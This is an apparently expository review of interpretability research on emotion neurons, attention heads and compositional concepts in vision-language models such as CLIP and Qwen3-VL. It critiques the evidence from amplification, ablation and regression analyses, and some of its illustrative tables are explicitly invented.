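The test used pictures of people, animals, cartoon characters and emojis that each showed one clear emotion, and included only those the model classified correctly. An image generator made a neutral copy of each picture. The model received either the original or the copy with the same neutral sentence, such as "I found a piece of paper in my pocket", and was prompted to continue the story with emotion.

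The model's image encoder gave the two versions nearly the same vector, with a cosine of 0.97. When asked about objects, background and identity, the models rated the versions the same in at least 96% of cases. But the pairs are slightly less closely matched than these figures suggest, because the generator's instructions also included removing or neutralising objects that convey emotion, such as a party hat or a threatening weapon. A neuron that responds to weapons could therefore be mistaken for one that represents anger.

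**Emotion directions.** For each pair, Zhang and colleagues took the activations at the last input token and subtracted the neutral version's from the emotional version's. They averaged the differences over the pairs in which the model's story expressed the right emotion. Adding the resulting direction to the activations had the most effect in layers 16 to 22 of the model's 36, peaking at layer 19.

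**Attention heads.** They then ran the model on the neutral picture, replacing one attention head's output at a time with its output from the emotional run. A head scored well if this moved the attention output at a later layer towards the emotion direction. The formula is the restoration measure above, but with similarity to the emotion direction in place of the score for an answer, because a story can express sadness in many ways and so has no single answer to score.

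**Neurons.** To avoid a separate run for every neuron, Zhang and colleagues used attribution patching, a form of gradient attribution based on the difference between the two runs. If R is the restoration score and x a neuron's activation, the neuron's score is

G = (x_emotional − x_neutral) · ∂R/∂x

For example, a neuron whose activation rises from 0.5 to 2.0 where the gradient is 0.1 scores 0.15. The gradient runs only through the part of each attention head that determines which tokens receive its attention, so a neuron that changes only the information the head collects from those tokens scores zero.

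This method found neurons associated with words such as "killing" in the middle layers and words such as "angry" in later layers. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a progression from the cause of an emotion to the emotion itself. The result is also consistent with some of the earlier neurons responding to weapons.

**Amplification.** Finally, they pooled the top neurons for all the selected heads and all four emotions (happiness, sadness, anger and fear) and multiplied their activations by 1.5. In a second intervention, they doubled the selected heads' attention scores for the image.

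The removal and restoration tests covered only the heads, and the reported results are for anger. Masking the heads made the stories express much less anger, and restoring them in runs on neutral pictures brought it back, while equal numbers of random heads had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the heads are necessary and nearly sufficient for expressing anger in the stories. The neurons were not tested this way, so the evidence for their role depends on amplification.

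### How much amplifying the neurons helped

This table shows the neuron results on three benchmarks, with the change from the unmodified model in brackets. "Top-30" means 30 neurons per head, which comes to 3.36% by the paper's count.

| Neurons amplified | MER2023 | CMU-MOSI | OV-MERD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.92 | 51.65 | 40.42 |
| Top-10 | 53.14 (−0.78) | 52.70 (+1.05) | 39.38 (−1.04) |
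| Top-20 | 56.05 (+2.13) | 54.16 (+2.51) | 40.51 (+0.09) |
| Top-30 | 59.12 (+5.20) | 53.89 (+2.24) | 45.76 (+5.34) |
| Top-40 | 57.23 (+3.31) | 51.64 (−0.01) | 40.42 (0.00) |
| Random-30 | 54.99 (+1.07) | 49.81 (−1.84) | 41.11 (+0.69) |

On MER2023, the top-30 group gains 5.20 points and random neurons gain 1.07, about a fifth as much. The 4.13-point difference amounts to about 17 of the benchmark's 411 pictures. With so few pictures, a single score at this level has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Comparisons on the same pictures can be more precise, but calculating their precision requires knowing how many answers changed. The table also gives only one result for random neurons per benchmark, so it doesn't show how much the result varies between draws.

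The effect depends heavily on the size of the group. The top-10 group does worse than no amplification on both MER2023 and OV-MERD+. Averaged over the four sizes, the gain on MER2023 is 2.5 points, less than half the gain for the best size. On OV-MERD+, amplifying the top 30 neurons per head helps a lot, but amplifying 20 or 40 doesn't help at all, and there is no obvious reason why.

Zhang and colleagues compared the sizes on benchmarks that also appear in their main results, and they describe no separate data for choosing the size. This favours the size they report, because the best of several noisy scores is partly the luckiest. The table allows a rough check, which is to choose the size on one benchmark and look at the other two:

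- Choosing on MER2023 gives top-30, which gains 2.24 points on CMU-MOSI and 5.34 on OV-MERD+.
- Choosing on OV-MERD+ also gives top-30, which gains 5.20 points on MER2023 and 2.24 on CMU-MOSI.
- Choosing on CMU-MOSI gives top-20, which gains 2.13 points on MER2023 and 0.09 on OV-MERD+.

So the gain probably isn't all luck. But the best group size may depend on the kind of picture. The two benchmarks where top-30 works best both use scenes from films and television series, while CMU-MOSI uses YouTube reviews.

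Higher scores on MER2023 could also come from answers that mention more emotions. A language model extracts the emotion words from each answer, and the answer counts as correct if the right emotion is among them. The score on OV-MERD+ penalises wrong emotions as well as missing ones, so the top-30 gain there is some evidence against this explanation.

Intervening on neurons alone helped much less in two other models. Across nine benchmarks, the average gain was 0.56 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.67 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Scores fell on several benchmarks, and these tests did not include random groups for comparison. Intervening on heads helped more overall, although in Qwen3-VL-4B random heads produced nearly half of the 5.20-point gain on MER2023. Using both interventions raised that model's MER2023 score to 66.03, but its CMU-MOSI score was 54.97, lower than the 55.86 with heads alone.

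### Side effects on other abilities

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the interventions affect only emotion by applying both together and measuring performance on general benchmarks. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture, CHAIR counts captions that mention an object that isn't there, and MME covers ten perception tasks.

| Model | POPE accuracy (higher is better) | CHAIR captions with a false object (lower is better) | MME score (higher is better) |
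|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 87.38 → 87.62 | 53.2 → 51.0 | 1661.1 → 1674.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.90 → 87.88 | 51.8 → 48.4 | 1704.3 → 1706.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 88.54 → 88.33 | 30.0 → 31.4 | 1574.4 → 1541.3 |

Most of the changes are small, apart from a drop in LLaVA-OneVision's MME score. Some abilities declined more than the total scores indicate. For instance, Qwen3-VL-4B's score for reading text fell from 192.5 to 185.0, while its scores for scenes and landmarks rose.

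The interventions also made Qwen3-VL-4B slightly more likely to find emotion in neutral pictures. Its accuracy at recognising them as neutral fell from 98.86% to 96.59%. Those percentages match 87 and 85 correct out of 88, so the drop may amount to two pictures. Its descriptions of them also became a little more emotional, rising from 1.43 to 1.59 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the emotional circuits are separate from general object recognition. The results fit that view, but they come from intervening on attention heads and neurons together, and amplifying neurons by 50% may be too small a change to disturb other abilities. Removing the neurons would be a stricter test.

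These results also cannot show that any neuron is specific to one emotion, because the amplified group mixes neurons for all four. Testing that requires changing the neurons for one emotion and measuring the responses for the others. Zhao and colleagues did this in their study of faces and speech, which included the removal experiment on Gemma-4-12B. Amplifying an emotion's neurons had roughly the opposite effect to removing them, often raising the response for that emotion more than for most others. The results differed for the neutral category. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise a neutral face mainly by ruling out other emotions, in which case there may be no "neutral" group.

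### How the effect grows with the number of neurons

Group size mattered a lot in Qwen3-VL-4B, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how an effect changes over a wider range of sizes in two text-only language models in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*. They derived a direction for each emotion and ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they add to the activations along that direction. They then zeroed the top k neurons in every layer at the last token of the input and summed across the layers how far the activations still pointed in the emotion's direction.

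In Llama-3.2-3B, the score fell sharply when they removed two to four neurons per layer, then levelled off as they removed up to 128. They concluded that a few neurons dominate the expression of emotion and reported the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B, but the Qwen figures don't level off. This table gives the change in score.

| Neurons removed per layer | Anger | Happiness | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
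| 2 | −100.3 | −153.5 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −171.2 | −260.0 | −0.4 |
| 8 | −296.6 | −338.7 | −0.8 |
| 32 | −497.7 | −473.9 | −3.1 |
| 128 | −657.1 | −635.9 | −9.8 |
| 512 | −836.6 | −795.6 | −41.7 |

Four neurons per layer produce only about a fifth of the largest effect for anger and a third for happiness. The highest-ranked neurons matter most. For anger, the top two in each layer account for about 50 points apiece, compared with about 0.3 for each neuron between the 256th and the 512th. But any cut-off leaves out many neurons that still contribute, so the researcher largely decides the size of an "anger group" in Qwen.

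The gap between chosen and random neurons is huge, partly because of how the test works. The researchers selected the neurons that push the activations furthest along a direction, removed them, and measured the activations' position along the same direction. That measurement is bound to fall somewhat, whether or not the model's text becomes less angry. Random controls can't correct for this, because the random neurons weren't selected for their effect on the measurement.

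Removing random attention heads did far more damage than removing random neurons. Removing one random head per layer in Qwen lowered the score by 128.5, more than removing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. With ten heads per layer, removing the top-ranked heads did more damage than removing random ones, but not always by much. Removing those for happiness lowered the score by 375, compared with 358 for random heads.

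A group can also be tested by its effect on the text a model generates, which is a separate measure from its effect on internal activations. Wang and colleagues combined neurons and heads into a circuit for each emotion and added the typical difference in activation for that emotion, without asking the model to express it. A separate language model judged that Llama's replies to new inputs expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time. In Qwen, with the intervention twice as strong, the average was 66.18%, with 100% for disgust, 86.67% for happiness and only 18.33% for anger. Yet strengthening the top neurons had moved Qwen's activations about as far towards anger as towards happiness. A group can therefore move a model's activations strongly towards an emotion but have much less effect on what the model writes.

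### Which intervention supports which claim

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking that copying the activations restores the behaviour, that removing them destroys it, and that both effects hold on new examples. It also recommends copying unrelated activations as a control.

| Intervention | Claim that a clear effect supports | What can mislead | Comparison to add |
|---|---|---|---|
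| Set the group to zero | The model needs the group | Activations outside the normal range cause harm, or backups hide it | Average or copied values, and matched random groups |
| Set the group to its average | The model needs the group | Averages can form combinations that never occur, or backups hide the loss | Matched random groups, and removal of likely backups |
| Copy the group from a picture without the concept into one with it | The model needs the group to tell the two pictures apart | The pictures differ in other ways, or backups hide the loss | Several kinds of picture pair |
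| Copy the group from a picture with the concept into one without it | The group is enough to restore the answer | A late group may only pass on an earlier result | Activations from an unrelated picture |
| Remove the rest of the layer | The group is enough within that layer | Other layers still do much of the work | Random groups of the same size left in place |
| Amplify the group | The group can influence the answer, and is enough if the concept's answer appears on neutral pictures | The model may give that answer for everything | Matched random groups at the same strength, and false alarms on neutral pictures |
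| Repeat any of these tests on other concepts | The group is specific to the concept | An average can hide losses on similar concepts | Separate results for the most similar concepts |

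## Whether a sum of neurons is a combined concept

Suppose that raising CLIP's success and grumpiness neurons together makes "jealous" its best match for a picture. The pair would then clearly influence the match, but CLIP might still represent jealousy in some other way and not build it out of success and grumpiness. An equation such as "jealous = success + grumpy" can express any of three claims, which are easier to tell apart for a phrase like "red car":

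- The score is readable as a sum. The match between a picture and "red car" equals a weighted sum of neuron activations.
- The parts are reusable. Whatever "red" contributes to "red car" it also contributes to "red house", including in combinations that played no part in finding it.
- The model computes the whole from the parts. It detects red and detects a car, and its match with "red car" depends on those two results.

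Even if a model had learned "red car" and "red house" as two unrelated concepts, its score could still be read as a sum.

### Every text has a list of weights

For a contrastive model, readability follows almost entirely from the algebra behind the emotion equations. If the attention weights and the vectors' lengths are fixed, the score is a sum of the last image layer's activations, weighted by the text's attribution vector, a = W v.

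This formula gives a list of weights for any text, including "jealous" and a nonsense phrase like "a purple tax on Tuesday", and even for a vector of random numbers. The existence of the list therefore isn't evidence that CLIP combines concepts, though it is informative if the largest weights for "jealous" fall on success and grumpiness.

The lists also add up whenever the text vectors do. If v₁ + v₂ = v₃, then W v₁ + W v₂ = W v₃, because W is the same for every text. So if the vector for "red car" is the sum of a "red" vector and a "car" vector, its list of neurons is the sum of their lists. This would result from how the text encoder works, even if no image neuron responded to red or to cars.

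### Raising two neurons separately and together

A factorial test, which changes two things separately and then together, is more informative. The researcher measures the score s with neither neuron raised, with only A raised, with only B raised and with both raised, and calculates

interaction = s(both) − s(A) − s(B) + s(neither)

If the two effects simply add up, the interaction is zero. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, apply the same formula to vectors. For the words "woman", "man", "queen" and "king", the interaction part of "woman" is

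¼ (woman − man − queen + king)

This is zero exactly when woman − man = queen − king, which is the well-known word analogy.

The scores in this table are invented. The last row belongs to a second imaginary model.

| Word | Neither | Success only | Grumpiness only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proud | 0 | 5 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Angry | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Jealous | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
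| Jealous (second model) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | +4 |

In the first model, raising the success neuron alone makes "proud" the best match, raising the grumpiness neuron alone makes it "angry", and raising both makes it "jealous". Addition alone produces the combined concept, so an interaction of zero isn't evidence against composition. In the second model, neither neuron alone strengthens the match with "jealous" much, so some later step must respond to the two together.

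The test is only worth running where an interaction is possible. In the last image layer of a contrastive model, with lengths and attention fixed, the algebra above guarantees an interaction of zero for any two neurons and any text. An interaction can come from several other places:

- Later layers. If a later neuron computes max(0, A + B − 1), and A and B are each 0 or 1, it is active only when both are 1.
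- Attention. Raising a neuron can change which positions or tokens the model attends to, and so change how much another neuron counts.
- The division by length. Suppose the image vector is (0, 0, 1), A adds 1 to the first entry, B adds 1 to the second, and the text vector points along (1, 1, 0). The cosines are 0, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.82, an interaction of −0.18, although the contributions to the sum add up exactly.
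- The conversion of scores into probabilities in a generative model. A researcher can avoid this one by using logits.

The division by length is a nuisance here because it is unrelated to jealousy. The researcher can report the sum before the division and compare the interaction with that of random pairs of neurons.

### Phrases that are nearly sums

The best evidence for reusable parts comes from CLIP's text vectors. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, tested whether the vector for a phrase is close to

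u(red car) ≈ u₀ + u(red) + u(car)

Here u₀ is the average vector over all phrases in a grid of attributes and objects. The vector u(red) is the average over the "red" phrases minus u₀, and u(car) is defined the same way. They call these vectors "ideal words" because u(red) is what "red" contributes on average across objects, rather than the vector CLIP gives to the word itself.

They tested these vectors on two collections of labelled photographs. MIT-States has photographs of objects in various states, such as a ripe apple, and covers 115 attributes and 245 objects. UT Zappos has photographs of shoes. The table shows how often CLIP chose both the right attribute and the right object.

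| Labels compared with the image | MIT-States | UT Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| Full phrases | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Separate real words | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

For MIT-States, 360 ideal words did better than all 28,175 full phrases. Accuracy is low in every row, so this isn't a demanding test of whether the sums preserve fine distinctions. The averages also include the phrases they are meant to approximate, although with 245 objects, any one phrase hardly affects the average for "ripe".

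A retrieval experiment tested reuse more directly. The task was to find a picture of a particular garment in a described setting, given five example photographs of the garment. Trager and colleagues took the text vector for a sentence such as "A person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", subtracted the average image vector for shirts, and added the average for the five photographs. This scored 37.0, where 100 means that the right picture always comes first. The sentence alone scored 17.6, a method that trains a new word for each garment scored 28.4, and adding the photographs' average without the subtraction scored 22.1. So the difference between one shirt and shirts in general, calculated from images, keeps much of its meaning when added to the text vector of a sentence that wasn't used to calculate it.

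There is also a reason to expect such sums. In this kind of model, the logarithm of the joint probability of a text and an image is the dot product of their vectors plus a constant, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities. As long as the image vectors span the whole space, phrases are exact sums if and only if the model treats the attribute and the object as independent given any image. Real phrases break this condition. In an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, "house" changes the meaning of "green" in "a photo of a green house", whereas the sum of the ideal words produces a green-coloured house. The sum gives a more literal reading than the encoder's own representation of the phrase.

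Some of the additive structure may not come from training. "Red car" and "red house" share a word, and Trager and colleagues (2024) point out that even a transformer with random weights gives nearly additive vectors when each factor has its own token. They tested this by training a small transformer on artificial data. When they scrambled the pairs so that the factors no longer matched the tokens, the additive structure was absent at the start and emerged with training. When the factors weren't independent in the data, training destroyed the additive structure that was there at the start. An additive pattern is therefore better evidence of learned structure for "king" and "queen", which have no word in common, than for "red car" and "red house". An untrained copy of the encoder would provide a baseline for phrases that share a word.

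*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) lists three properties that a model should have if it recognises familiar parts in new combinations. It proves that, under standard training, these properties require the model's vectors to be sums of one component per concept, with components for different concepts at right angles. In the paper's experiments, CLIP, SigLIP (another contrastive model) and the image-only DINO had this structure only in part, and how much of it they had correlated with how well they handled unseen combinations.

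That correlation makes it more likely that the additive structure matters for recognition. But neither the correlation nor the proof shows that single neurons have a special role, because rotating the space preserves sums and right angles. A model could meet the condition perfectly even if the component for "red" were spread over every neuron in the layer.

### How CLIP's late layers assemble a neuron

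Sums of vectors don't show how the image network computes its answer, but the connections between its late layers give some idea. In the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which is smaller than the version with the published emotion equations, the last layer has 2,048 neurons. Each adds a newly computed value to one copied from the same neuron in the previous block, then applies a ReLU to the total.

Some of these neurons combine two subjects. For neuron 11, the copied value responds to American football and the new value to babies. Their sum responds mostly to babies but also to football. For neuron 2, one value responds to hats and the other to trucks and swear words, which helps explain why the neuron responds to both hats and some rude words. A neuron that responds to both Trump's face and his printed name might arise in the same way, from a detector for the face and one for the text, but this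 is a guess.

Such cases seem to be rare. For about 86% of the neurons, over 90% of the input comes from the copied value, so the last block mostly passes on concepts that earlier layers have already formed. (These shares are rough, because each comes from a single artificial image optimised for the neuron.)

Adding two detectors also combines them differently from the emotion equations. Neuron 11 fires for either babies or football, whereas "jealous" is supposed to require both success and grumpiness. The network comes closer to building a concept from parts in an earlier layer, where a detector for woolly hats has strong positive connections from a neuron for domes and strong negative ones from neurons for sombreros and boots. These connections suggest that the network uses roundness to recognise a hat. Confirming this would require switching off the dome neuron and checking whether the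 hat detector responds less to hats.

### Composite concepts without the expected parts

A model may recognise a composite concept well even when its scores for the parts don't add up to it as expected. *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (Yun, Bhalla and colleagues, 2022) tested this on MIT-States and on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species annotated with features such as wing colour and bill shape.

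They had CLIP score each image against a sentence for every part, such as "this is ripe" and "this is apple". They then trained a linear classifier to predict the composite concept from these scores, and a second classifier to predict it from the true annotations. If CLIP's scores reflect the parts properly, both classifiers should give their largest weights to the same parts, for example "ripe" and "apple" for "ripe apple".

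| Largest weights that fall on the true parts | MIT-States | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on true annotations | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| Classifier trained on CLIP's scores | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| All parts of a concept correct, true annotations | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| All parts of a concept correct, CLIP's scores | 22.5% | 0.0% |

On MIT-States, the classifier trained on CLIP's scores found the right object 68.5% of the time but the right attribute only 34.3%. The zero for birds adds little to the 37.6%, because each species has annotations in 28 categories and all of them must match. If the errors were independent, even a 90% success rate per category would give a complete match for only about 5% of species.

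The bird classifier still identified 52.6% of photographs correctly from CLIP's scores. When Yun and colleagues replaced those scores with the true annotations at test time, its accuracy fell to 8.0%, compared with 98.0% for the classifier trained on the annotations. It had evidently learned to use the scores in a way that has little to do with the concepts they are named after. The size of the body part doesn't seem to explain this, since the classifier matched the nape's colour more often than the larger wings' (56.4% against 41.7%).

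A further control is a problem for explanations of recognition by named parts. On MIT-States, the classifier scored 6.9 with CLIP's scores for the named parts, 7.0 with the raw image vector, and 6.2 with random directions in place of the named parts. (The measure combines accuracy on familiar and new pairs, and a perfect classifier would score 100.) Almost all the useful information was already in the image vector, and naming the parts added very little.

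There are good objections to the negative reading. On MIT-States, substituting the true annotations raised the score from 6.9 to 30.0, so that classifier had learned many of the right connections. The substitution also replaces CLIP's graded scores with zeros and ones, which the classifier was not trained on. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes well-calibrated scores. Their test also uses sentences chosen by people as the parts, not neurons. CLIP's training data rarely included captions like "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle", and CLIP might build its bird concepts from parts missing from the list.

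San Francisco may be a case of this last kind. The algebra guarantees that the words "San Francisco" have a list of neuron weights, so when OpenAI reported that the concept didn't decompose into "California" and "city", it meant that the list had no short, recognisable summary. Even that decomposition would have been incomplete, because "California + city" describes Los Angeles equally well. Other concepts, such as bridges, hills or the style of the houses, would have to distinguish the two cities.

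The test for reusable parts is also hard to run on a proper name. "Red" appears with hundreds of objects, so one can average over them, but "San Francisco" is paired only with California, which leaves no other states to compare. OpenAI's report is informal and gives no measurements, but it shows that a model can recognise something reliably even when the obvious human definition doesn't describe how the model does it.

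### Which property belongs to which object

Sums have a particular difficulty with pictures of several objects. Suppose the vector for a scene is the sum of the vectors for its objects, and the vector for each object is the sum of a shape and a colour. Then

(cube + red) + (ball + blue) = (cube + blue) + (ball + red)

The sum records which properties are present but not their binding, meaning which object has which property. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) generalize this observation in *Is CLIP ideal?*, arguing that no model of CLIP's type can represent both the content of a scene and its bindings.

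The argument has two steps. First, the vector for an image of two objects should match both objects and nothing else. The vector that does this best points along the sum of the two objects' vectors, if the vectors for all the objects in the world roughly cancel out. Second, the vector for a red cube should stay close to those of other cubes and also match the word "red", so it should be the vector for a cube plus a small amount of the vector for "red". If "red" is equally typical of cubes and balls, that amount is the same for both, and the equation above follows.

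The proof's weak point is the word "best", because the stated requirements are only inequalities, for instance that an image of a cube and a ball matches "cube" better than "cone". Adding a small term that depends on how colours and shapes are paired could separate the two scenes and still satisfy every inequality. In the factorial test, this term is the interaction between colour and shape, which the proof leaves out. The proof therefore explains why binding tends to be weak in a model that mostly adds, but it doesn't prove that binding is impossible.

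The results fit this reading. The table gives accuracy at choosing the caption with the right pairing. For the last column, Kang and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a small network on the similarities between every image patch and every caption token.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Patches compared with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes (CLEVR) | 25.0% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| Objects in natural colours | 50.0% | 63.1% | 95.7% |
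| Photographs (Visual Genome) | 50.0% | 61.8% | 68.1% |

CLIP does no better than guessing on the rendered shapes, where any colour can go with any shape. It does better on the other two, perhaps partly because captions with the usual pairing, such as a yellow banana, are more often right.

The last column is the strongest evidence against the claim that CLIP can't bind. The small network receives only the table of similarities, not the image or the caption, so the patches and tokens must retain at least some information about the pairings. CLIP loses much of it when it reduces the image and the caption to one vector each. In the same way, neurons for "red" and "cube" could be active at the same position in the last convolutional layer, and pooling into one vector would then mix them with "blue" and "ball". An analyst who averages each neuron's activation over the whole picture would also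 discard the pairing, even if the network had kept it.

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, examine neurons to find the cause of binding errors. They made 500 images with one to five simple objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions, and recorded 24,576 units in a transformer version of CLIP. These units are the outputs of the feed-forward layers, not the hidden units inside them. For each unit, they counted the features in the 30 images that activated it most. They then used entropy to find the most selective units.

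Even among the selective units, many responded to several features. Unit 563 in layer 16, for example, is selective for squares, circles, pink and red. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested whether a unit active for both "red" and "square" makes it harder for CLIP to represent which object is red. They calculated an overlap score for each pair of features from the 1,000 most selective units. Pairs with more overlap tended to have image vectors that were closer together and easier to confuse, though the paper describes the correlation as weak.

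The overlap score doesn't really measure overlap. It adds a unit's preference for one feature to its preference for the other, so a unit that responds only to red counts as much towards the overlap of red and blue as a unit that responds equally to both. Multiplying the two preferences would avoid this. The confusion measure also has a problem. It counts images that lie closer to the average for the wrong feature, which can happen even when CLIP hasn't attached a colour to the wrong shape.

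A unit that responds to several features needn't cause binding errors, because several such units together can still identify one combination, as the two features for tigers did. A better test would be to switch off unit 563 and others like it, then check whether CLIP confuses "a red square and a green circle" with "a green square and a red circle" more or less often than it does when the same number of random units from the same layers are switched off.

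## How the analyst's choices shape the result

CLIP's trained weights determine the list of neuron attributions for a given sentence. The equation "jealous = success + grumpy" summarizes several such lists in two terms, and the analyst made at least seven decisions to produce it. Most were reasonable, but even two options per decision would allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports the result of one.

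### Auditing the equation for jealousy

The word list probably matters most, because the regression picks out neurons that distinguish "jealous" from the other words. The attributions in this example are invented.

| Neuron | Jealous | Angry | Proud | Envious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grumpiness | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Couple | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the analyst divides a total weight of 1 among the neurons, with no negative weights, to get the largest gap between "jealous" and its closest rival. If "angry" is the only rival, the best choice is the success neuron alone, with a gap of 4. Adding "proud" rules that out, since "proud" scores higher than "jealous" on success, and the best choice becomes half success and half grumpiness, with a gap of 1.5. If "envious" is also added, the best choice is the couple neuron alone, with a gap of 1. The equation changes from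 "success" to "success + grumpy" to "couple", although the attributions for "jealous" stay the same.

A reader could judge this if the paper printed the exact word list and refitted the equation after removing some words and adding near-synonyms.

The wording of the prompts could matter for a reason specific to this word. English uses "jealous" both for envy of someone's good fortune and for suspicion of a partner. All three of the paper's templates are in the first person, and people who post "so jealous!" online are often looking at a friend's holiday. A template such as "a photo of a jealous husband" might favour a neuron for couples over one for success. The effect of rewording is easy to compute, because the attributions change by exactly W(v₁ − v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the two sentences' text vectors. (The paper's figures attribute the groups to "I feel jealous", which isn't one of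 the three templates it lists.)

Three prompts per word don't help much with this, since they share both the word and the point of view. Refitting the regression three times, leaving out one template each time, would at least show whether success and grumpiness still appear in the group. With 30 varied templates, the analyst could report how often each neuron enters the group.

The sparsity penalty determines how many terms a reader sees. Suppose the neurons for success and grumpiness each add 1 to the score for some picture, and the other 2,558 neurons in the layer contribute 0.01 each. If those small contributions are all positive, they total 25.6, nearly 13 times as much as the two named neurons add. If their signs vary at random, they mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.5. The same short equation could describe both cases. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know what share of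 the score the named neurons account for and in what order other neurons enter as the penalty weakens.

Goh and colleagues then removed neurons that respond to bigrams, which they describe as a step after the regression. The remaining weights were fitted with those neurons included, so they may not separate the words on their own. If the regression had used a neuron for the letters "je" to recognise "jealous", neurons for meaning would have added less to the fit. Refitting without the bigram neurons could therefore bring in new terms. The paper would need to list the removed neurons, state the rule for choosing them, and give the equations from removing them before and after fitting.

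Short labels can also change how a result is interpreted, because one word can cover several things a neuron might respond to. The paper's equation for "surprised" includes celebration, which OpenAI interpreted in its announcement as possible delight or wonder. But a celebration neuron might respond to balloons and cake, in which case the equation could reflect photographs of surprise parties and have little to do with how surprise feels. "Success" could likewise mean trophies, business suits or the word "winner", and each would suggest a slightly different account of jealousy.

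A label can leave out much of what a group of neurons responds to. Goh and colleagues also combined the neurons that respond to Russia on a map, and found that the combination responds strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that white nationalists in the United States adopted as a symbol. They suspected that Russians wouldn't see Pepe as a symbol of Russia, and suggested that the neurons represent Russia as Americans understand it. Readers would notice such cases more easily if researchers showed examples from the whole range of each neuron's activations and listed the labels they rejected next to the one they chose.

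The last decision is which equations to print. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* shows groups for 14 emotion words in its figures and gives equations for two more in the text. If the list had 72 words, these 16 are 22% of it. They may be typical, or they may be the ones that made the most sense, so the share of readable equations could be anywhere from 22% to 100%. Printing every equation, or a random sample, would settle this. The paper describes one failure, San Francisco, but one example doesn't show how common failures are.

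Apart from checking the labels, the audit needs only CLIP's weights, its text encoder and a regression, so an analyst could easily try all 128 combinations and report how many pair success with grumpiness.

### What the likeness to feeling wheels could mean

Goh and colleagues say their atlas of emotion words resembles the feeling wheels that psychologists made by hand. They take this as a sign that the attribution vectors have a structure like the one found in emotion research. However, Willcox's original wheel is a practical aid, often used in couples counselling according to Cleveland Clinic's *How To Use a Feelings Wheel* (2025), so the atlas's resemblance to it doesn't show that the vectors match research findings about emotion.

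The charts also differ in how many core feelings they have. A *Feelings Wheel* handout on the website of the University of Chicago's Education Lab has five (happy, angry, sad, afraid and ashamed), Willcox's wheel has six, the modern wheels closest to the CLIP atlas have seven, and the psychologist Robert Plutchik's has eight. An analyst who chooses the number of factors after seeing the results can find a chart to match almost any number.

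A likeness judged by eye can also be misleading. Suppose two people each sort 72 words into six groups of 12 at random. Of the 2,556 pairs of words, each person puts 396 in the same group, or 15.5%. The two will agree about whether a pair belongs together

0.155² + 0.845² = 0.74

of the time. An agreement of 74% therefore means nothing here, and a score such as the adjusted Rand index, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be more informative. The paper gives no score.

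Even a high score would leave open where the structure comes from, since the words came from a wheel and the vectors from a text encoder. If two words have text vectors vᵢ and vⱼ, the similarity of their attribution vectors is

aᵢ · aⱼ = (W vᵢ) · (W vⱼ) = vᵢᵀ (WᵀW) vⱼ

If WᵀW were the identity matrix, or a multiple of it, this would just be the similarity between the text vectors, and the image neurons would have no effect on how the words cluster. The real WᵀW surely differs, but the paper doesn't measure how much that changes the atlas.

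| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The text vectors alone give the same groups | The text encoder supplies the structure |
| A language model that never saw an image gives the same groups | Ordinary language use is enough |
| Emotion words drawn from a large dictionary form no such groups | The wheel's makers supplied the structure when they chose the words |
| The groups appear in the average neuron activations for pictures of each emotion, with no text involved | The image neurons have the structure themselves |
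| The attribution vectors match people's judgements of similar feelings better than the text vectors do | The image side adds something of its own |

Cosine similarity or ordinary clustering would be enough for all of these comparisons. The fourth result would be the strongest support for the paper's interpretation if the people who labelled the pictures hadn't chosen their labels from the same wheel.

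### Theories of emotion behind the labels

The atlas roughly matched the axes of valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Excitement is high on both, and boredom is low on both. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, so they are hard to distinguish on these axes. Finding these axes in CLIP therefore doesn't show whether it has specific neurons for anger.

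Psychologists have long disagreed about whether emotions like anger are distinct kinds. The basic-emotion approach assumes that each of a few emotions has a typical facial expression, with some variation around it. The theory of constructed emotion treats "anger" as a category whose instances differ with the person and the situation. An angry person might scowl, laugh or keep a straight face, depending on what the situation calls for.

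Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They concluded that people do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for a face to reveal what someone feels. These two findings are compatible, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people scowl in 30% of their angry moments and 5% of their other moments, and are angry 10% of the time. The share of scowls that come from anger is then

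0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.40

A scowl makes anger four times as likely as before, yet most scowls mean something else, such as concentration.

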